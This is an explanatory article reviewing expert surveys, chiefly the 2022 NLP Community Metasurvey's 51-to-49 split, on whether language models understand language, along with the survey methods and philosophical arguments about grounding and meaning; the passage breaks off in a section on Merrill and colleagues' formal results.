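# Surveys of AI researchers and philosophers on whether language models understand

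## What the surveys ask and whom they ask

In at least six surveys between 2018 and 2025, researchers asked experts whether machines understand language, whether they are intelligent, or whether they are or could be conscious. The experts were mostly people who build or study such systems, along with philosophers and scientists who work on consciousness. In the best-known result, from a 2022 survey, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, split 51 to 49 on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language. The other surveys used different questions and different groups of respondents, so their figures aren't directly comparable with that one.

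### Language models and the dispute about them

A language model is a computer system trained to predict text. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the usual training method. Engineers take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and feed it an enormous quantity of writing from the web and from books. They hide part of a passage, the network guesses the missing part, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the next guess slightly better. After many rounds, the network amounts to a very detailed statistical record of which words go together.

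A language model also produces text by predicting words. Given "She put the kettle on to make a cup of", it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The probability is high for "tea", lower for "coffee" and close to zero for "gravel". The program draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Companies usually turn the model into a chatbot by training it further so that its output suits what users want. Unlike a text-only model, a multimodal model also learns from other data, such as images or sensor readings.

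Nearly everyone agrees that the output reads well, but people disagree about whether the models understand it. Many sceptics think the procedure just described is enough to show that they don't. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a Spanish-language paper on these systems, sets out their argument, which goes back to the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors: a model picks words by statistics, without regard to their meaning, and so is a "stochastic parrot" that repeats patterns from its training data. In a thought experiment, Bender imagines someone who knows no Thai, not even the alphabet, in a library full of Thai books. With unlimited time, that person might learn which marks tend to follow which, and might even produce passable replies, without ever finding out what any of it means. Mitchell and Krakauer give the everyday example of a model that can use the word "tickle" correctly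 but has never felt a tickle.

People on the other side point to the quality of the models' writing and to their scores on tests of whether one sentence follows from another or which sense a word has in context. But models can sometimes score well by relying on superficial clues. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test in which it read a short argument and chose which of two statements fitted it. Researchers then noticed that words like "not" in the statements helped BERT pick the right answer. When they altered the test to remove this clue, BERT did little better than guess. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that subtler clues of the same kind remain in other tests. One result about an early model is little evidence of how later ones work, but it explains why a high score rarely settles the debate.

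The Eliza effect, named after a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, is people's tendency to see understanding in anything that replies to them. Because of this tendency, a casual impression of a chatbot is poor evidence of whether it understands.

### Understanding, intelligence and experience

The survey teams asked about three different concepts, which commentary on AI often conflates. Even Mitchell and Krakauer, when they summarise the sceptics, explain attributions of "understanding or consciousness" by the same Eliza effect, although one attribution could be right and the other wrong.

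Understanding language means, roughly, grasping what words and sentences mean, as opposed to knowing how to arrange them. Intelligence is broader and need not involve language. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) drew ten criteria for intelligence from a published list of 72 definitions and other literature. The criteria include reasoning, planning and generalisation, which they defined for respondents as "successfully handling new types of data and situations". Someone could call AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess better than any human, intelligent but deny that it understands language, since it doesn't process any. Someone could also accept that a customer-service chatbot understands the complaints people type into it, but refuse to call it intelligent because it can't handle unfamiliar problems.

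Subjective experience is a separate concept. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) defined it for respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", and gave seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. Most of the surveys use "consciousness" for much the same idea. Sentience is narrower and covers only experiences that feel good or bad.

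A person can attribute understanding to a machine without taking a position on whether it has experience. Masley (2026) defends the claim in the title of *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, and says at the outset that the argument neither assumes nor tries to show that AI has experience. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, similarly distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. Fleming is willing to call today's models "alien intelligences" but doubts both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious".

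Respondents may still tie the concepts together. Højer and colleagues defined ten possible criteria of intelligence, then added "language understanding" and "consciousness" and let respondents interpret those two terms themselves. Anyone who regards consciousness as essential to intelligence will say that an unconscious machine isn't intelligent, however clever its output. That answer reflects opinions about both consciousness and intelligence, and readers can't separate the two from the total alone.

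### How an expert survey works

A survey item is one question or statement, in the exact words that respondents saw. The 51-to-49 result comes from an item in Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022). *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* asked people whether they agreed that, with enough data and computing power, at least one generative model that had learned from text alone "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

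A researcher could agree with that statement while believing that no language model in 2022 understood language, on the grounds that a vastly larger one might. So it would be wrong to report that half the field thinks language models understand language. The survey also deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to use the word as they thought the research community should. Højer and colleagues asked much more directly whether *current* systems are intelligent. The two questions measure different opinions, even when the same people answer both.

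The answer options matter as well. Michael and colleagues offered four: agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree and disagree. They left out a neutral middle because they wanted people to commit themselves, but respondents could still opt out by saying that the question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough, or that they preferred not to answer. The headline figure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = (agree + weakly agree) ÷ (everyone who took a side)

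Suppose that 100 people answer an item. Twenty agree, 25 weakly agree, 25 weakly disagree, 20 disagree and 10 opt out. The agreement rate excludes those who opted out, so it is 45 out of 90, or 50%, although only 45 of the 100 agreed even weakly and only 20 agreed without reservation. In the real survey, the share of respondents who opted out was below a fifth on every item and below a tenth on most.

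Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Comparing the guesses with the actual answers shows how well researchers know one another's opinions.

Then there is the matter of who answers. The target population is the group that a survey's authors want to describe. For Michael and colleagues this was active researchers in natural language processing, which they pinned down as anyone with at least two papers in three years at the publication venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional society. By their count 6,323 people qualified. Of the 480 who completed the survey, 327 met the condition, and the published percentages rest on those 327 alone. (Mitchell and Krakauer give the 51% as a share of all 480, which is the wrong base.)

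The response rate is the share of those invited who take part. The 2022 survey's response rate is unknown because invitations went out partly through Twitter, mailing lists and a conference, and nobody knows how many of the 6,323 people in the target population saw one. About 5% of that population answered. Dreksler and colleagues could calculate a response rate because they emailed a random selection of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a journal. 9,407 of the emails arrived, and 582 people, or 6.2%, answered at least the first question.

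A low response rate, such as 5% or 6%, distorts a survey's result only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. If the 327 respondents had been chosen at random, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Self-selection can add an error of any size, and no formula can calculate it. The risk is greatest when a survey's topic attracts people with a particular view. To try to prevent this, Dreksler and colleagues said in the invitation only that the survey had to do with AI, and they gave respondents a voucher worth about $50.

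Other surveys had less control over who responded. Højer and colleagues distributed theirs through social media and mailing lists, and they concede that it may have attracted people unusually interested in "intelligence". Even so, many respondents quit after filling in their background details. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) recruited 67 people through research groups and professional contacts, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find conscious computers likely or important. They say they weren't trying to represent expert opinion in general, so their figures are best read as the considered opinions of this informed group.

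Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues surveyed a narrower group in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, people who attended the annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. Their sample amounts to about 37% of attendees at the 2018 meeting and 16% at the 2019 meeting. A large 2020 poll of professional philosophers reached 23% of its target population, but most of its questions were not about machines, and only about 1,100 respondents saw the ones that were.

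| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Number of answers | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francken and colleagues | June 2018 to August 2019 | Consciousness researchers at two conferences | 166 | Consciousness |
| Poll of philosophers | October to November 2020 | Academic philosophers, mainly in English-speaking countries | 1,785 (about 1,100 on machines) | Understanding; consciousness |
| Michael and colleagues | May to June 2022 | Published researchers in natural language processing | 327 | Understanding language |
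| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | Published AI researchers; US adults | 582 researchers; 825 adults | Subjective experience |
| Højer and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | Researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields | 303 | Intelligence |
| Caviola and Saad | February to March 2025 | Selected experts on AI, philosophy, forecasting and conscious computers | 67 | Subjective experience |

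The last row covers more than language models, because Caviola and Saad asked about any computer system capable of subjective experience, including simulations of a brain. They also told respondents to consider only systems whose capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly things can go for them, is at least roughly that of a typical human, which excludes machines with only faint experience.

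### What the respondents had seen

The first three surveys in the table predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The consciousness researchers answered before the existence of GPT-3, the 2020 model that first drew wide attention to language models. The language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 knew GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, a model about three times as large, but not the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people would soon use.

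How badly an answer dates depends partly on the tense of the question. The 2022 item was about what some model could do in principle, so the question is the same today, even if people might now answer it differently. But to someone filling in Højer and colleagues' questionnaire in December 2024, "current systems" meant a quite different set of models than it would now. Forecasts about subjective experience fall in between, because respondents have to guess both how the technology will develop and what experience requires.

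Fieldwork for the most recent survey in the table ended in March 2025, well before Fleming wrote on 1 December 2026 of AI's "staggering advances in mathematics" over the previous few weeks. Fleming also credited current models with capacities that people firmly associated with the human mind only a few years ago. The survey also predates an experiment on everyday language, reported in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), in which people found sentences by OpenAI's GPT-5 about as meaningful as sentences by other people.

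## The 2022 survey of language-processing researchers

In May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) for their opinions on 32 disputed statements about their field. They called the project the NLP Community Metasurvey because respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer. Only three of the statements concerned whether machines can understand language. The rest covered topics such as the influence of private companies, the ethics of releasing easily misused systems, and how far bigger models would take the field.

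### How the team designed it

The team took the idea from the first PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009. They asked professional philosophers for their views on the big questions of their subject and for estimates of how popular each view was. (The 2020 poll of philosophers belongs to the same series.) Bourget and Chalmers suspected that the received wisdom in a field often rests on "what most people think most people think", which can be quite different from what most people think.

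Michael and colleagues suspected the same of their own field, and they thought such mistakes did harm. A researcher may spend pages defending a claim that nearly every reader already accepts, or build an argument on a premise that half of them reject. An early-career researcher may drop a promising topic because they believe reviewers look down on it.

The survey team looked for issues that researchers already argued about in public, especially ones where people seemed to think they were in the minority or to assume that everyone agreed with them. They brainstormed a long list, voted on it, kept roughly 30 questions, tried them out on about 26 people in February and March 2022, and changed some of the wording as a result. In a comment under *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post about the results, a team member recalls that the trial participants often nudged them towards framings that people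 saw as controversial. Choosing questions this way makes an even split a little less surprising than it would be on a question picked at random, but it didn't guarantee one. On the same survey, 88% agreed that the field focuses too much on optimising test scores, and 89% agreed that its research has had a positive impact on the world so far.

To belong to the target population, a researcher needed two papers from any of five conferences and two journals. A doctoral student with two recent papers could therefore qualify, while an eminent linguist who published elsewhere would not. The rule helped by giving everyone the same group to make guesses about. In the instructions, the team estimated that group at about 5,650 people, which it later revised to 6,323. Of the 327 respondents who qualified, 73% worked in academia and 58% lived in the United States. The US share was much larger than among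 the professional association's members.

Michael and colleagues gave $10 to charity for each person who finished the questionnaire, which they estimated took about 20 minutes. It had 32 statements and asked for a guess to go with each, which left less than 20 seconds per answer, even without counting the questions about respondents' backgrounds. In the 2023 version of their paper, they acknowledge that people probably answered fairly quickly and may have replaced a hard question with an easier one. For example, a hurried respondent asked about what some text-only model could do with enough data might instead have answered whether GPT-3 seemed to understand anything.

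### The answer options and the undefined word

On the four-point scale, "weakly agree" and "weakly disagree" covered even the slightest leaning, and the instructions gave "depends, leaning positive/negative" as an example. The instructions also explained when to opt out:

- "Insufficiently informed on the issue" was for people who didn't understand the statement or its subject well enough to have an opinion.
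- "Question is ill-posed" was for people who rejected the choice between agreeing and disagreeing, or who thought the statement had no coherent interpretation.
- "Prefer not to say" was for people who weren't comfortable giving any of the other answers.

This design suits the team's purpose of finding out which side people lean towards, but it is poor at showing how firmly they lean. Michael and colleagues warn that the totals probably include many people who don't strongly hold the opinion their answer indicates.

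The survey's designers left "understand" undefined because they thought any definition would annoy some respondents and might settle the question in advance. For example, if understanding means producing appropriate replies, a large enough text-only model could obviously do it, but if it means connecting words to things one has seen and touched, a text-only model obviously couldn't. Respondents relied on their own idea of how the community should use the word, so each answer reflects both what they think machines can do and what they think "understand" should mean.

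Many respondents complained in the comment boxes that they would have preferred a fixed definition of "understand". Yet only 3 to 5% marked any of the three statements as ill-posed, or about 10 to 16 of the 327 respondents. People could want a fixed definition and still answer using their own. The low percentage is good evidence that nearly everyone could attach some meaning to the word, but not that they all attached the same one.

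### The three statements about understanding

Respondents split 51 to 49 on the first statement, that some text-only model with enough data and computing power "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

Nearly every phrase in that sentence makes it easier to accept, and only the restriction to text is demanding. A single model would make it true, even one that doesn't exist yet. The model can be any size, and its understanding can differ from a person's as long as it isn't trivial. Anyone who disagrees with the literal sentence therefore takes the very strong position that no text-only model, however large, could understand language in any non-trivial sense. The 49% who leaned towards disagreeing are at least as striking as the 51% who leaned towards agreeing, although some of the 49% may have read the sentence less literally.

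The second statement was the same except that it replaced the text-only model with a multimodal one, for example a model "trained with access to images, sensor and actuator data". (Actuators are motors and other parts that let a machine act on its surroundings.) Agreement rose to 67%. The rise fits the argument behind Bender's Thai library, that text alone doesn't connect words to things. But respondents may have pictured very different systems, from a program trained on captioned photographs to a robot that handles objects.

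Only 36% agreed with the third statement, that researchers can, in principle, find out how well a model understands language "by tracking its performance on text-only classification or language generation benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard set of test problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Classification benchmarks test how well a model sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and generation benchmarks test how well it writes.

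Some of the 64% may have been thinking of the superficial clues that let BERT do well on a test of arguments. Others may think researchers should look inside the model instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Ellie Pavlick's argument that researchers should study whether a model's internal representations have the right structure. Widespread irritation with benchmarks probably played a part too. Although the statement included the words "in principle", people who were frustrated with the benchmarks of 2022 may have answered with those in mind.

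Men were also a good deal more likely than women to agree with the text-only statement, as were US residents compared with Europeans.

### What respondents expected of one another

Respondents made their predictions at the end of each group of statements by choosing one of five bands for the agreement rate: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. The team averaged the predictions by treating each band as its midpoint, so 20–40% counted as 30%.

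The table gives the averages from Michael and colleagues for the three statements about understanding and one about scaling (making models bigger and training them on more data).

| Statement | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Some text-only model could understand language | 49% | 51% |
| Some multimodal model could understand language | 60% | 67% |
| Text-only benchmarks can measure understanding | 47% | 36% |
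| Scaling up existing techniques will solve any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |

The prediction for the text-only statement was almost exactly right. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers disagree about the statement and know that they do. They add that an author writing for the whole field shouldn't treat either answer as obvious, because about half the readers will disagree.

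The lesson is sound because it follows from the 51% alone, but the close match is weaker evidence than it seems that researchers *know* how divided they are. Across all 32 statements, average predictions ranged only from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. People who aren't sure tend to guess near the middle, as the team points out, and such a guess happens to be right when opinion is evenly split. An average of 50% can also come from two camps, one expecting hardly any agreement and the other nearly complete agreement. Nor were more confident respondents more accurate. The 5% who were completely confident in their predictions missed by an average of 20.9 percentage points, slightly more than any other group.

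Respondents correctly expected the multimodal statement to be more popular than the text-only one, though they underestimated the gap. They were less accurate about testing, where they expected nearly half of their colleagues to trust text-only benchmarks, but only about a third did.

Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on the statement about scaling. They thought 47% of their colleagues believed that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, larger versions of established techniques would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application" in the field, but only 17% did. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public conversation about ever-larger models poorly reflected the views of the field as a whole.

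The scaling statement is easy to confuse with the text-only one because both involve a lot of data and computing power. The scaling statement is that existing techniques can solve every important problem, while the text-only statement is that some non-trivial understanding is possible, perhaps with techniques nobody has invented yet. So the 51% who agreed with the text-only statement did not necessarily think that bigger models were all the field needed.

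The predictions can also be used to choose between answers. Dražen Prelec and two co-authors proposed in 2017 that when only a well-informed minority knows the answer to a factual question, the best choice is the answer that proves more popular than people predicted. They reasoned that people who know an unusual truth often also know that most others will get it wrong. This rule would favour "yes" on the multimodal statement and "no" on the testing statement. On the text-only statement, the two-point difference is too small to favour either side. Michael and colleagues mention the rule but decline to treat the surprisingly popular answers as true. That seems right, because nobody already has the correct answer to what counts as understanding, and a gap between prediction and result can just as easily come from the tendency to guess near the middle.

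### How the views fit together

The published totals don't show how individual respondents combined their answers, but subtraction recovers part of the picture. Imagine 100 people who took a side on every statement. Of these, 51 think that a text-only model could understand language, and 36 think that text-only benchmarks can measure understanding. Even if all 36 are among the 51, that leaves 15 people who accept the first statement and reject the second. In general, for any two statements A and B:

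share who accept A and reject B ≥ (share who accept A) − (share who accept B)

If the same people answered each item, at least 15% think that a model could learn to understand language from text, but that text-only benchmarks couldn't measure how well it understands. Michael and colleagues say only that some respondents may hold this view. The share could be as high as 51%, if everyone who trusts the benchmarks also thinks that text alone can't teach understanding. Those two views are consistent, since a written exam can test a student's understanding even though the student didn't learn everything from writing.

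In the same way, at least 67 − 51 = 16% think that a multimodal model could understand language and a text-only one couldn't. This minimum is probably close to the actual figure. Someone who thinks text could be enough has little reason to think that adding pictures would ruin it, so nearly all of the 51% should also be among the 67%. If all of them are, the respondents divide as follows:

- 51% think that text alone could be enough.
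- 16% think that a model would need something besides text.
- 33% think that neither kind of model could understand language.

The 51 to 49 split doesn't show this division. Almost a third of those who rejected the text-only statement would grant understanding to a model trained on more than text. Only a third of all respondents reject understanding in both kinds of model, and even they haven't ruled it out for machines in general, since both statements were about generative models.

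These calculations may overstate the guaranteed minimums because each percentage excludes the people who opted out of that statement, and they weren't necessarily the same people each time. If 5% opted out of each statement and the overlaps made each group as small as possible, the minimums, as shares of all respondents, would fall from 15% to about 9% and from 16% to about 10%. Both groups would still exist, and such extreme overlaps are unlikely.

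The scaling statement gives a larger minimum. At least 34% of respondents (51% − 17%) thought that a text-only model could understand language but doubted the more ambitious claim that scaling up existing techniques would solve every important problem.

The two beliefs did tend to go together, though. Michael and colleagues measured the correlation between answers to each pair of statements, on a scale from −1 (the answers move in exactly opposite directions) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (they rise and fall in perfect step). Agreement with the text-only statement correlated at 0.30 with agreement with the scaling statement. It correlated at 0.42 with the view that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, which usually means a machine that can match people at most kinds of mental work. It correlated at −0.38 with the view that some important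 problems will require explicit representations of language structure from linguistic theory, such as word senses or syntax.

The team describes two loose camps, language-model optimists and pessimists. They found that the single pattern that best summarised all the answers and background details was a general attitude to large-scale modelling. The text-only statement carried more weight in that pattern than any other statement. But the pattern accounted for only 11.7% of the variation among respondents, and most people held a mixture of views that didn't fit neatly into either camp.

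The 51% is harder to interpret because researchers are divided into camps. Michael and colleagues think the answers are probably somewhere between sincere beliefs and signals of allegiance. A researcher tired of hype about large models might have disagreed with the text-only statement because it sounded like something an enthusiast would say, without thinking much about what a hypothetical model with unlimited text could do.

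### Common misreadings

The most common mistake is to report that half of NLP researchers think existing language models understand language, when the statement was about what some model *could* do. Michael and colleagues are partly to blame, because their abstract describes the field as split on "whether language models understand language" and their charts use the label "LMs understand language" ("LMs" means language models). Respondents saw only the full statement, not the label.

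*Where AI researchers agree*, an article on the news site The Decoder, makes a subtler version of the same mistake. It reasonably presents the question as whether models like GPT-3 could understand language with enough data and computing power, but then reports that 49% "see no signs of this". That is an observation about existing models, while the 49% made the much bigger claim that such understanding isn't possible. A respondent who saw no signs of understanding in 2022 but expected a future text-only model to achieve it belongs with the 51%.

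Mitchell and Krakauer avoid that error. They quote the statement in full and explain that it concerns whether such models could ever understand language in principle. But they wrongly base the 51% on 480 respondents, a total that includes 153 people outside the target population whose answers weren't counted in that figure. The Decoder also wrongly says that the 480 participants amounted to about five percent of the target population. Only the 327 respondents who belonged to that population made up the five percent. Had all 480 qualified, they would have made up nearly 8%.

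The 51% also reflects a nearly even split rather than a majority verdict in favour of machine understanding. If 310 people took a side, for example, the split would be 158 to 152, and four people changing their minds would have reversed the result. Some of the 158 would have agreed only weakly. The 51% concerns models that have learned only from text, so the 67% is a better starting point for a chatbot that has also learned from images.

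### No repeat since 2022

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the survey. The closest successor is the questionnaire by Højer and colleagues, but they asked about intelligence and about current systems, so their results can't show whether opinion on the 2022 statements has changed. In June 2026 the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2026) asked members to fill in a short survey before the annual presidential address, but did not mention machine understanding in the announcement.

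Authors therefore still rely on the 2022 result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) cites it as evidence that the field is split, and correctly reports that about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language. *Representational Inertia* (2026), a paper on reversing behaviour that a model has picked up in later training, prints several outputs in which a model agrees with an almost identical statement. The paper labels these outputs as agreement with the user, and they can't replace a new survey of researchers.

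In the 2023 version of their paper, Michael and colleagues wondered how views on scaling and artificial general intelligence had changed since the survey, given the release of GPT-4. Quanta Magazine (2025) later interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about the arrival of large language models and found that its speed had taken many in the field completely by surprise.

Opinion on the text-only statement may have moved less than opinion on what current models can do. Better models give people who agreed in 2022 little reason to change their minds. People who disagreed on the grounds that text has no contact with the world could accept every new achievement and still disagree, especially since many newer models also learn from images. The people most likely to have switched are those who disagreed because they doubted that text-only training could ever produce competent language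 use. The survey had no question about reasons, so nobody knows how many of the 49% who disagreed were in this group.

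## What respondents could mean by "understand"

Michael and colleagues did not define "understand," so two respondents with identical expectations of text-only models could have given opposite answers. People in this debate use the word in at least five senses, and some of those senses determine the answer before any evidence is considered.

### Five senses of the word

The least demanding sense is competent use. In this sense, people understand English if they can answer questions in it, follow instructions and take a hint. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a colleague whom others praise only for being on time. Competent readers infer that there is little else to praise, and models often can too. Anyone who used the word this way would easily have agreed with the 2022 statement, since it allowed a model of any size and as much text as necessary. They should also have accepted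 that text-only tests can measure understanding. Only 36% of respondents accepted this, so most probably didn't have competent use in mind, although annoyance with benchmarks may have lowered that figure.

A more demanding sense of "understand" requires an internal model of what the text is about. Someone who understands a story keeps track of who is in which room and can work out what would happen if the door were locked. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding roughly this way, as having concepts of things, situations and causes. Respondents who held this view had to judge whether learning to predict text could ever produce such a model.

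Two experiments published after the survey, both described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, show how hard that judgement is. In one, Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The researchers could work out the board position from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to flip a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. In the other, Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but they did badly when the researchers introduced unusual detours, and a street map reconstructed from their predictions was full of impossible streets. According to the textbook, a network learns a coherent model only where its data cover enough of the possibilities, as random Othello games do and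 sensible taxi routes don't. Since the 2022 statement assumed "enough data", a respondent who thought understanding requires an internal model had fairly good reason to agree.

Others reserve "understand" for a system that can connect words to things in the world. To understand "coconut", it must be able to pick out a coconut. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system without such connections to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese. A respondent with this sense in mind would reject the text-only statement and probably accept the multimodal one. At least 16% appear to have answered this way.

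Understanding can also mean grasping what a speaker intends. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes linguistic meaning, which an expression has in every context, from speaker meaning, which is what someone uses it to convey. "It's cold in here" has the same linguistic meaning whether the speaker is making small talk or wants the window shut. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), uses "understand" in the sense of grasping speaker meaning. A respondent who followed this usage would disagree with the text-only statement. They wouldn't necessarily change their answer for a model trained on photographs, because a photograph of a room doesn't show that anyone wants the window shut.

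Finally, some people mean the conscious experience of a sentence making sense, as when a mumbled line in a song suddenly becomes clear. They would reject both statements unless they thought a language model could be conscious.

The words "in some non-trivial sense" make agreement easier because a single sense is enough. They exclude trivial senses, such as the one in which a voice-controlled lamp understands "on". But a respondent who cares most about conscious grasp should still agree if they also accept competent use as a real, if lesser, kind of understanding. The instruction to use "understand" as the community should use it made agreement harder, because it encouraged respondents to pick their preferred sense and ignore the rest.

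### The argument that text can't teach meaning

Bender and Koller gave the best-known argument for rejecting the text-only statement, two years before the survey. It runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. Training on text alone supplies only form.
3. So training on text alone can't teach meaning.

By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a set of pairs:

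M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across), and M contains the pair (e, i) whenever people can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A listener does this using the expression's standing meaning, which stays constant across its uses, and guesses about the situation and the speaker's state of mind. Standing meanings also link language to something outside it, so on this account a text-only model can't learn them either.

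To get from the premises to the conclusion, Bender and Koller also need to assume that form doesn't carry enough information for a learner to work out what the form relates to. They state this assumption separately and use a thought experiment about an octopus to try to make it plausible.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, since a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to reply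 to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because A assumes that a person at the other end means something by it. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and Bender and Koller think the deception fails at this point.

They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models are far better at such requests. The octopus story supports the claim that the octopus doesn't know what the words refer to, and a separate prediction that its replies will eventually go wrong because of this. The improvement in later models casts doubt on the prediction but has no bearing on the claim about reference.

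Another difference is that the octopus has read only two people's messages, whereas a language model was trained on accounts of bear attacks, survival manuals and a good deal of physics. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text is irrelevant, since people constantly have new things to say and no stock of memorised replies could cover them all. This argument works against a model that memorises, but it is weaker against one that learns general rules from text and applies them to new cases, as the Othello network seems to have done.

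Their conclusion is narrower than people often assume, because by "language model" they mean a system trained only to predict text. They accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the other data reflect what speakers intend. They also exempt systems trained on reading-comprehension tests, because someone has marked how the texts in those tests relate in meaning. A respondent could therefore accept the whole argument and still agree with the multimodal statement. The argument also doesn't cover many current chatbots, which learn from images and from further training on what users want.

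### Objections and replies

Some critics deny the first premise. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. Knowing what "aunt" means is mostly knowing how it relates to "sister", "parent" and "child". *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that nobody learns "justice" or "prime number" by having someone point at one. Text is full of information about such relations, so a text-only model could learn a lot of meaning in this sense. Piantadosi and Hill also argue that if meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to one another, researchers can't rule it out from the training data alone and have to examine those states.

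Bender and Koller anticipated a version of this objection. They reply that a web of relations among expressions is only a deeper kind of syntax and leaves out what people use language for, which is to convey something to somebody. Harnad's dictionary supports them, because some words in a web of definitions must be connected to the world, though perhaps only a few. In a 2022 experiment that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a small grid written out as text, with a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north". GPT-3 then handled direction words missing from the examples. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. It seems to have learned from text how directions relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to connect the whole set to the grid. A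 sceptic can fairly answer that those examples provided a little grounding. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes the intermediate position that if a language model's words can refer to things at all, they will do so through relations among its representations.

Another objection is that, although words must refer to things, a speaker can refer to something without having had contact with it. People can talk about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to people who had met him. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), argue that models trained on that community's writing may inherit its references in the same way. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the opposite view.

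The second premise, that text-only training supplies only form, is open to the objection that text carries traces of the world. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that text-only models arrange colour words in much the same pattern as human colour perception. Computer code is a clearer case. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub and then asked to run one. They think the request is absurd, because the code doesn't include instructions for executing it. But colleagues pointed out that programmers also write unit tests, short pieces of code that specify the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could learn from these tests, but only if its designer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and they count that as partial grounding.

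Since 2020, models have also begun to act. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that an agent which deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "delete" and "file". The textbook says this weakens the octopus argument, though it notes that the feedback arrives mostly as text and changes the model itself only if developers use it for further training. Bender and Koller themselves list file systems among the things outside language that people can talk about, which strengthens the example. The textbook reports no known test of whether acting changes how a model represents words.

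*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats whether models understand as secondary to where meaning arises between a person and a model. It develops the part of the octopus story in which A makes sense of replies that the octopus didn't understand. But this does little to help a respondent judge the 2022 statement, because a reader can find meaning in a reply whether or not the writer understood it.

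Christopher Potts and five co-authors, in their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), found no decisive reason to think that future models couldn't understand language, and no guarantee that they could. Respondents who shared this view would have agreed if they took "could" to mean "might, for all anyone knows", but if they took it to mean that such understanding is definitely possible, they had no clear answer to give on a scale without a neutral middle.

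### What Merrill and colleagues proved

The exchange about unit tests was precise enough to analyze mathematically. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could work out from assertions, which are statements that two expressions have the same value, such as "assert x == 3" in code. Their imaginary learner gets more help than any real text could give, because it can pick any two expressions and any context, ask whether the expressions have the same value there, and always get a true answer.

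The learner passes if it can "emulate" the language. It needs a program R that turns each expression into a representation, asking as many questions as it likes as long as it eventually stops. It also needs a program D that compares two representations without asking anything further. For all expressions a and b that are valid in a context c, the following must hold:

a and b have the same value in c ⇔ D(R(a), R(b), c) = "same"

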